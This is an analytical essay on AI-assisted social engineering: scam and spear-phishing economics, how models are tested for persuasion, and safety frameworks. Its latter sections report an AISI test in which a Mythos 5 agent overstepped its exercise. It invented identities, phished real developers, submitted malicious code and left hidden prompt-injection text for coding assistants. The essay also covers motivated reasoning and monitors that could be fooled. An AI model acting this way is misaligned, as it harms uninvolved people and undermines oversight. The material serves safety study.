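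A poor stand-in for people can reverse the result of a comparison. In MindGames, human persuaders beat o3 only when the target was a rational bot. A model trained on that bot would have learned to choose carefully what information to reveal, which real targets didn't require.

Training can also make a simulator's faults more harmful, because the model learns to produce whatever the simulator overrates. Meta's ad writer tended to write texts that were too long, so the researchers added a penalty for length. Excessive length is easy to notice and correct, but if a simulated clerk were slightly too trusting of one kind of excuse, the attacker might not find out until a real clerk rejected the excuse.

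*LLM-Stackelberg Games* (Zhu, 2025) mathematically models a sender who can't observe what the recipient is thinking. The sender starts with a guess about how the recipient responds to each possible message and chooses the approach that would work best if the guess were right. The sender then revises the guess to better match what the recipient actually does. At equilibrium, the approach is the best one given the guess, and no other guess of the same kind would fit the recipient's behavior better.

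In Zhu's phishing example the recipient is another language model, so the example doesn't show how well anyone can guess a person's responses. The revision step also requires real responses, which are scarce. Simulation can probably help an attacker discard clumsy drafts, but it can't supply facts about the clerk that nobody has put into it.

### Why some scammers write implausible messages

An attacker who doesn't know who is susceptible can also write a message that only susceptible people answer. Herley (2012) uses this idea in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* to explain emails about stolen millions in West Africa, which most readers find absurd. Sending the emails costs almost nothing, but each person who replies takes up the scammer's time, and most of those who would answer a more believable story would back out before paying. The absurd story keeps them from replying.

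Herley's model has six quantities:

- N is the number of people the scammer could engage in conversation.
- d is the share of them who would end up paying.
- G is the net gain from someone who pays.
- C is the cost of a conversation with someone who doesn't.
- t is the share of the payers whom the scammer engages.
- f is the share of the non-payers whom the scammer engages.

The expected profit is

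profit = N × [d × t × G − (1 − d) × f × C]

A scammer who talks to everyone has t = f = 1 and makes money only if

d > C / (G + C)

Otherwise the scammer has to filter. A looser filter lets in more payers but also more non-payers. Loosening it raises profit until the rise in t divided by the rise in f falls to (1 − d)/d × C/G. Beyond that point, the extra non-payers cost more than the extra payers bring in.

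In one of Herley's examples, 1% of people would pay, and a payer is worth nine times the cost of a wasted conversation. The filter ranks a random payer above a random non-payer 90% of the time. The table shows the results in dollars for 10,000 people, with a conversation costing $20. The last column uses the same people and filter but assumes that AI cuts the cost to 20 cents.

| | $20 per conversation | $0.20 per conversation |
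|---|---|---|
| Net gain from each payer | $180 | $199.80 |
| Share of payers needed to profit from talking to everyone | 10% | 0.1% |
| Profit from talking to everyone | −$180,000 | $18,000 |
| Payers engaged with the best filter | 34% | 99% |
| Non-payers engaged with the best filter | 1.3% | 64% |
| Profit with the best filter | $3,500 | $18,400 |

At $20 per conversation, a plausible message that everyone answers would ruin the scammer, so an absurd message is more profitable even though it puts off two-thirds of the people who would have paid. At 20 cents, filtering people this way adds only about $400 to the profit. Cheaper conversation therefore removes most of the reason to write absurd messages, and switching to plausible ones nearly triples the number of victims, from 34 to 99, even though the AI in this example is no more persuasive than a person.

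The result depends on the total cost of a conversation, which includes more than labor. People who see through the scam may report it, and the scammer then loses accounts and phone numbers. If these losses brought the total to $2 per conversation, talking to everyone would only break even.

Herley also notes that when victims are rare, the scammer needs a very accurate filter, but building one might require hundreds of examples of people who paid. If 1% of people pay, finding 300 who do takes about 30,000 conversations. That would cost roughly $600,000 at $20 per conversation, or $6,000 at 20 cents, before subtracting what the victims pay. Cheap conversation therefore makes learning from people affordable too, but not when only one person in a million would pay.

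Using AI to talk to victims also weakens a defense that Herley proposes, which is to waste scammers' time with people who seem like plausible victims but will never pay. Volunteers already do this for fun, but they waste very little of a scammer's time if an AI system does the talking.

### What a click costs

The Braunschweig experiment allows a direct comparison between cheap mass emailing and careful human work. Czybik and colleagues write in their introduction that $150 was enough to send AI spear phishing to all 3,310 recipients, or 4.5 cents per email. They also give the cost as 3 cents per email, which would total $99. Their detailed accounts support the lower figure. They list $20 for web searches and about $100 for computing, so 4,010 emails cost about $120, or 3 cents each.

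The human writer spent 700 minutes on 100 emails and got 24 clicks, which is about 29 minutes per click. The table prices that time at two hourly wages from the profitability analysis below, the American average of $34.55 and a world average of $2.25.

| | Cost per email | Cost per click |
|---|---|---|
| AI, at $150 in total | $0.045 | $0.45 |
| AI, at 3 cents per email | $0.03 | $0.30 |
| Human, American wage | $4.03 | $16.80 |
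| Human, world-average wage | $0.26 | $1.09 |

Each click cost less with the AI than with even a writer paid $2.25 an hour, and the person who got these results was a senior security researcher. But the AI figures leave out the work of building the system and reading every email before it was sent.

When the number of targets is limited, a more expensive click can be the better choice. The human's emails got about 14 more clicks per 100 delivered, and each email cost about $4 more at American wages. The extra cost is justified if a click is worth more than about $29 to the attacker. A click is probably worth less than that in most phishing, but it could easily be worth more in a fraud involving an $86,000 invoice.

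### Profit per hour

*Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* extends the comparison from clicks to money. It estimates

profit per hour = (click rate × conversion rate × payoff − fixed cost) / hours per email − hourly wage

Nobody has a good estimate of the conversion rate for phishing, which is the chance that a click leads to a payment, so the researchers used rates from legitimate marketing: 0.6% for real estate, 2.35% for the median industry, and 7.9% for food and drink. The payoff of $136 per victim is an industry estimate. They allowed one minute of human time for each fully automated email and 30 minutes for each expert one.

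| Conversion rate | Expert, American wage | AI, American wage | Expert, world wage | AI, world wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6% | −$33.70 | −$11.20 | −$1.40 | $21.10 |
| 2.35% | −$31.10 | $65.70 | $1.20 | $98.00 |
| 7.9% | −$22.90 | $309.60 | $9.40 | $341.90 |

The AI and expert emails had practically the same click rate, so the whole difference comes from the time per email. But the table compares the results of a shared email with the cost of individual ones. If the experts' 30 minutes are divided among the 24 people who got their shared email, each email takes 75 seconds, and the experts earn about $80 an hour instead of $1.20 at the median conversion rate and the world wage. AI may still have an advantage with larger and more varied audiences.

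The profits also depend on a 54% click rate among paid volunteers. With the 10.4% click rate from Braunschweig, the AI's $98 an hour would fall to about $15, and at American wages the phisher would lose money. The paper acknowledges that its estimates probably make phishing look too profitable, because they leave out the time it takes to turn a click into a payment.

Building the system would cost another $16,120. According to the paper, an attacker would have to target 2,832, 9,878 or 45,860 people to break even, depending on the conversion rate. At the Braunschweig click rate, the middle figure would rise to about 66,000. That is still a small number for a criminal who sends millions of phishing emails, and the cost of the AI itself hardly affects the result.

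### When volume can replace knowledge of the individual

If an attacker doesn't care who pays, tripling the number of emails brings in about as much money as tripling the success rate of each one. AI greatly reduces the work of writing more emails, while raising the success rate may require research, better judgment or long trial and error. Attackers can therefore rely on volume instead of knowledge of each person when there are many similar targets, any of them will do, and one failure doesn't alert the rest. Consumer scams fit this description well, as do attacks on a large organization where one employee's password is enough, although colleagues can warn one another.

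Sending more messages makes a campaign easier to recognize, because details repeat. Czybik and colleagues note that a filter could have picked out their emails by the names of the invented senders alone.

With a single guarded target, more attempts are a poor substitute. Let p be the chance that an attempt succeeds and r the chance that a failed attempt raises an alarm that ends the campaign. An attacker who keeps trying until one or the other happens succeeds with probability

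p / [p + (1 − p) × r]

With invented figures of 1.6% for p and 30% for r, an attacker with unlimited attempts on a single target would succeed only 5% of the time. An attacker who made one attempt on each of a hundred companies would succeed at least once about 80% of the time. Tripling p to 4.8% would raise the chance with the single target to 14%, an improvement the attacker can't get by sending more email.

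The profitability analysis makes an exception for this kind of case, using the example of the 2016 spear phishing of John Podesta, who ran Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign. The attackers wanted Podesta's emails, so even thousands of clicks from other people would have been worth little to them.

An attacker can still prepare for such a target by practicing on others. From the results of campaigns against a thousand companies, a model could learn which pretexts accounts clerks tend to accept, but not whether this clerk calls the builder whenever an account number changes. To find that out without risking an alarm, the attacker would need another source, such as the company's mail.

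## How AI models are tested for social engineering

Like an attacker who wants to practice, an AI developer needs a way to test whether a new model could defraud an accounts clerk, but the developer can't rob real clerks to find out. Testers therefore use stand-ins for the victim, and every kind leaves out something that matters in a real fraud.

### Why a coding benchmark can't do the job

A coding benchmark gives a model programming tasks, runs its programs against a set of checks, and reports the share that pass. A high score suggests that the model could build the software for the warehouse fraud, though criminals can already rent most of that software. But none of the checks depend on what another person believes or decides.

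Coding scores could still indicate how well a model deceives people if the two skills improve together, as many language model abilities do. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports that Grok 4.20 solved 53% of a set of hacking challenges, up from 43% for the older Grok 4, but won a game that measures manipulation only 8% of the time, down from 13%. Two models are too few to establish a pattern, and xAI doesn't say how many games they played. The drop could easily be chance if each model played 100 games, but almost certainly wasn't if each played 1,000.

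Test results also depend on whether a model is willing to attempt the task. On AgentHarm, a benchmark that asks models to carry out openly malicious tasks such as fraud and harassment, Grok 4.20 complied with 30% of requests. That figure measures willingness and is little evidence of whether a victim would believe what the model wrote. xAI ran the manipulation game without safeguards to separate willingness from persuasiveness.

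### Who stands in for the victim

| Stand-in | What the test measures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated target | Success against one particular program or model, over as many attempts as the tester likes | Whether people react the same way |
| Paid role-players | How people respond live to requests and excuses | The fear of losing something real |
| Consenting volunteers | Small real actions, such as opening a link or installing an app | The wariness of someone who hasn't signed up for a study, and large requests |
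| Staff in phishing drills | Behavior at work, among people who don't know which message is the test | Long conversations, and whatever happens after the click or the login |

Simulated targets are by far the cheapest, and a tester can get a very precise success rate from them, but that rate may not show how well the model would do against real people. For example, a developer who had tested o3 only on the rational bot in MindGames would have badly underestimated how well it persuades people. A simulated target that is too gullible would lead to an overestimate.

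Tests that use people as stand-ins for real victims are limited mainly by their low stakes. The volunteers who played company secretaries for Figueiredo and colleagues gave away passwords that protected nothing, and the students and staff who texted with an AI for a week installed a harmless app. Phishing drills come closest to ordinary conditions, but an employer is unlikely to let one continue until someone wires $86,000 to a stranger.

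Almost all these tests also leave out the last probability in the chain, that no check stops the fraud. A volunteer at home has no finance department to catch the fraud, and a drill ends when the employee clicks or enters a password. A model could therefore do very well in all these tests and still achieve little against a company that calls its suppliers back to verify requests.

In an early Google DeepMind study, *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024), Phuong and colleagues had Gemini 1.0 models chat with paid participants while pursuing a goal the participants didn't know about. In one version the model tried to get the person to click a suspicious-looking link, and in another to run suspicious-looking code. A real attacker would make the same requests, so the trials were closer to social engineering than most persuasion experiments, which measure opinions or donations.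 Across all the study's tests, the team found early warning signs but no strong dangerous capabilities. The models are now nearly three years old, so the trials are useful today mainly for their design.

### Games between two models

Developers have more often tested a model's social engineering on another model. xAI used MakeMeSay, a game from OpenAI in which an attacking model has to get a defending model to say a secret codeword without using the word itself. The attacker loses if the defender guesses the codeword or hasn't said it after 15 turns. xAI's defender was a version of its small Grok 3 Mini model with reasoning turned off.

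xAI concludes that Grok 4.20 poses no significant risk from advanced persuasion, because it did poorly on a particularly simple test. This would follow if nobody could manipulate people without first being good at the game. But steering a chat toward one word without revealing it is closer to a parlor game than to fraud. A thief who wants the clerk to change an account simply asks her to change it, and what has to stay hidden is who is asking. xAI also gives no human score for the game, although it does for most of its biology tests, so it is hard to know whether 8% is poor by human standards.

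OpenAI's other game, MakeMePay, is more like a scam. One model plays a con artist, and the other has $100 that it can give or keep. In its GPT-4.5 system card (2025), OpenAI reported that GPT-4.5 got paid more often than the other models it compared, largely by asking for only two or three dollars. Another system took in more money overall. The ranking therefore depends on whether one counts payments or dollars, which a single headline score doesn't show.

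Other tests measure how much a model helps a human criminal. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has developed a way to measure how much text-based models can help with three complex fraud and cybercrime scenarios. Such tests are relevant to scam compounds, where even a model that is mediocre at conning people on its own could make human workers more productive.

### Where safety frameworks put the ability

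Leading AI companies publish safety frameworks, which list the abilities they consider dangerous enough to test for and what they will do if a model has them. The companies have disagreed about whether to include persuasion.

OpenAI's first *Preparedness Framework* (2023) tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, weapons and autonomy. It rated a model "medium" if the model's content was about as persuasive as typical human writing, and "critical", the highest level, if the model could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interest. OpenAI rated GPT-4o and o1 medium, which allowed it to release them.

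In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risk categories it tracks. Under the revised framework, a tracked risk has to be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what was possible before, and either sudden or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through its rules for model behavior, its limits on political campaigning with its products, and investigations of misuse. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, told *Fortune* that the change was a mistake, given how persuasive language models were becoming.

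The decision is easy to defend for ordinary fraud by OpenAI's own standard. The FBI's complaint center recorded about $21 billion in losses from all internet crime in 2025, so even if AI had caused all of it, the total would have been well short of the hundreds of billions of dollars in the standard. Many victims never report their losses, though, and the figure doesn't cover the whole world. The standard is also meant for catastrophes, and the old "critical" level was an odd fit for fraud because a scammer can make money by persuading one person in a hundred.

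Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its *Frontier Safety Framework* in September 2025. Its threshold covers models that someone could misuse to change beliefs and behavior systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, also lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that companies signing its safety chapter must assess. OpenAI signed the code, so it still has to consider persuasion even though it dropped the category from its own framework. The 2025 versions of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* set thresholds for weapons and automated AI research but not for persuasion.

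The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory uses "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" for risks it considers intolerable. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), it tested 18 models and placed most in the yellow zone for persuasion and manipulation, while none crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks. The lab drew each line separately, so these results don't show that the models were better at manipulating people than at hacking. It also counted a shift in another model's opinions as successful persuasion. The framework also includes a test in which several AI agents cooperate on a fraud, but the lab gave that test no risk rating.

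Most of these categories are about changing many people's minds. xAI, for example, describes the danger as large-scale disinformation and damage to how society forms its beliefs. That description doesn't cover a thief who gets one clerk to update one bank account, so a company could follow such a framework carefully without ever testing for this kind of fraud.

### An attack nobody asked for

In all the tests so far, the model is told to persuade someone. In July 2026, AISI unintentionally found out what some models do without that instruction.

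AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs with seven models between July 25 and 28. AISI was comparing two simulated company networks that it uses to measure hacking ability, and each agent had to break in and retrieve a protected piece of data. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. Neither condition reflects how the public gets these models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations.

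Anthropic's Mythos 5, a restricted model for cybersecurity work, took 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) warns against treating these counts as rates. AISI's figures by run are 9 of 43 for Mythos 5 (21%) and 1 of 35 for GPT-5.6 Sol (3%). The warning still applies because the two models may not have worked under the same conditions, and most of the 19 actions belonged to a single agent's campaign.

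That agent was running Mythos 5. According to The Hacker News, it searched the internet for anything connected with the exercise and found a software project whose name happened to match a word in the exercise's theme. Another coincidence led it from there to a second developer. Neither developer had anything to do with AISI. The agent concluded that if it could get malicious code into one developer's program, a machine inside the exercise would install the update and give the agent access.

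Writing malicious code was not enough, because the project was open-source: anyone could propose a change, but a maintainer had to accept it. The agent researched the maintainers, submitted the malicious code along with a working bug fix, and invented several identities to press for approval. It used a second account to say it had reviewed the code and found nothing wrong, then thanked that account from the first. It also sent the developers messages and files under false names. Finally, it left hidden instructions for any AI coding assistant that might read the project's pages, in effect trying to manipulate software as well as people.

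Then another user warned publicly that the code was malicious. The agent claimed it had included the code by accident and replaced it with a new malicious version, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. The Record's *Anthropic AI agent faked identities, phished real developers* reports that the agent also arranged further endorsements and timed them to look independent. The maintainer refused the change anyway. The campaign had lasted 34 hours. AISI credits a human maintainer with catching the code, but according to the press accounts the other user gave the first warning, which may have contributed a good deal to the refusal.

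AISI's own monitoring detected unusual data leaving its systems on July 28, and AISI stopped all the runs within about an hour. It found no evidence that anyone was harmed.

According to Semafor's *Anthropic, OpenAI models attempt to fool humans*, other AI agents had recently broken into real systems during tests, but without any obvious attempt to con humans. In AISI's test, deception was the main strategy. AISI had not told the agent to deceive anyone, but it had not prohibited deception. In some runs, a faulty task description led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the rules. But agents also misbehaved in runs where they had all the instructions they needed, so the faulty description can't be the whole explanation.

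### Replaying the decision

At first AISI couldn't tell whether the agent knew its targets were real, because the agent had called them "personas" in its reasoning, as if they were characters in the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested how much it mattered whether the agent believed the targets were real.

When an agent works for a long time, software periodically replaces its history with a summary so that it doesn't exceed what the model can read. The AISI researchers took the summary from just before the agent submitted the malicious code. They removed misleading words such as "persona" and added up to 16 clarifications that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. They then let the model continue for up to 50 turns, while another model simulated the responses of websites and people so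 that nothing reached the real internet. Separately, they asked the model whether going ahead would harm anyone.

With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 began to answer more than half the time that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the rules, but its behavior didn't change. With all 16 clarifications, it continued the attack in all 25 attempts. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in three of 25. Järviniemi and colleagues reasonably find those three cases concerning, but the instruction stopped the attack in the other 22, so a plain prohibition worked much better than facts from which the model should have drawn the same conclusion.

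The model often gave bad reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated. When asked directly, it cited a file in the project meant for an AI coding assistant in 90% of its answers, although human developers also keep such files. In about half, it treated the maintainer's invitation to contribute as bait. The researchers listed 15 kinds of invalid argument, and every one they observed favored the conclusion that let the attack continue. They call this motivated reasoning and suspect that training that rewards finishing tasks may encourage it, but they had no access to the training data they would need to check.

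Other models had the same inconsistency to a lesser degree. Six of the seven in the main comparison often continued the attack in situations where they said, when asked, that it would harm real people. When they were asked simply whether the maintainer was real, the gap between their answers and their actions was clear in only three.

### How often models attempt it

The researchers also built 100 simulated hacking exercises to find out whether the July campaign was an isolated case. Each exercise began with a summary of failed attempts. The researchers recorded how far the model went against outsiders, including whether it tried to deliver malicious code to them.

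| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for stopping when it didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or against the rules |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or against the rules |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or against the rules |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or against the rules |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or against the rules |
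| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

The reasons come from the models' own written reasoning, which may not reflect what drove them. If they are roughly right, the two zeros at the bottom mean different things. GPT-5.5 seems to have stopped because the attack looked too difficult, so a more capable model with the same inclinations might go through with it. Opus 5.5 gave the right reason, but it and other recent Anthropic models also suspected a test of their conduct much more often than Mythos 5, which raised that possibility in only 2% of its runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't say how much of the improvement comes from behaving better and how much from recognizing tests better. GPT-6 Astra's 32% may overstate what it would do to real people, because it stated in 89% of runs that the results it was getting were fabricated.

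One stage of these exercises was social engineering of a simulated human reviewer. Opus 4.8 created a fake identity in 27% of its runs and reached the reviewer in 6%. It ran out of room for its reasoning in most runs, so both figures might otherwise have been higher. The test measured how often a model tries to deceive someone, but because the reviewer was simulated, it didn't measure how often a real reviewer would be deceived.

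Anthropic published a separate analysis on October 23, the same day as AISI's. Its researchers also replayed the transcript. When they started from one particular point, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models, according to Kumari in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*.

| Situation | Result for Mythos 5 |
|---|---|
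| Original exercise: any unsanctioned action | 9 of 43 runs (21%) |
| AISI's 100 simulated exercises: tried to deliver malicious code | 60% |
| Anthropic's replay: started the attack | 83% |
| AISI's replay with 16 clarifications: continued the attack | 25 of 25 |
| The same, with an instruction not to attack | 3 of 25 |

The rate is higher when the agent has gone further before measurement begins. The replays start with an agent that has a plan and has spent hours working on it, whereas most agents in the original exercise never approached an outsider. Only the first figure comes from an ordinary run, and even that figure depends on the exercise being very hard and, in some runs, wrongly described to the agent.

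### Anthropic's response

In August, Anthropic told Axios that the incident showed the need for a broader conversation about how to evaluate capable agents safely (*Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*). Its October analysis, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), was more critical of the model. It confirms that the actions affected real people and organizations, but notes that the safeguards it uses on general-release models were off. According to Arghire's *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (2026), Anthropic considered the behavior severe.

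Anthropic also said that its internal systems would have flagged the behavior immediately, according to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. This may well be true of fake accounts and malicious code sent to a stranger. But Järviniemi and colleagues point to a different Mythos 5 incident. Anthropic's own analysis of it found that one of its monitors would probably have missed the problem because the model's reasoning made its actions look acceptable. A monitor that reads an agent's reasoning is somewhat like the clerk, in that it gets a plausible account from the party under suspicion and needs another way to check it.

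### The step that only a person could grant

The July campaign is a rare case of an AI system that could perform an act but not achieve its effect alone. The agent could write the code, submit it and open accounts without anyone's agreement, but it could not accept its own change. At that point it turned from programming to deceiving people. No coding benchmark would have revealed this turn, and neither would a persuasion test, because in those tests the model is told to persuade from the start.

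The attempt fits the weak version of the claim that people are the hard part. Better code would have made the change harder to recognize as malicious, but the agent already had a working bug fix to offer and still needed the maintainer to accept it. The attempt is weaker evidence for the strong version, which concerns an accurate model of the particular person. The agent researched its targets but repeatedly and wrongly concluded that they were not people. A better understanding of the maintainer might have produced a more convincing approach. It might equally have led the agent to give up, since no machine in the exercise was going to install the program.

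The agent failed because somebody read the code. Its endorsements and excuses were all claims about the code, which anyone could inspect. The accounts clerk can't check an invoice by inspecting it, because one with false bank details looks exactly like one with true details. In this respect, open-source review is easier to defend than an accounts office.

A single failure is also almost no evidence about a tactic's success rate, since a tactic that works on 90% of maintainers still fails one time in ten. Being reasonably confident that the rate is below 10% would take about 29 independent failures in a row, because a tactic with a 10% success rate would fail that many times in a row just under 5% of the time (0.9^29). Researchers should not run these tests on unsuspecting volunteers on the internet, but software projects could agree to them in advance, as employers do with phishing drills,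 and the tests could include the review that comes after the persuasion.

AISI thought that the margin had been narrow in several cases and had depended on human vigilance, which may not last. The agent had also written hidden instructions for AI coding assistants. If maintainers leave more of their reviewing to these assistants, an attacker may no longer need a person's approval at that step.
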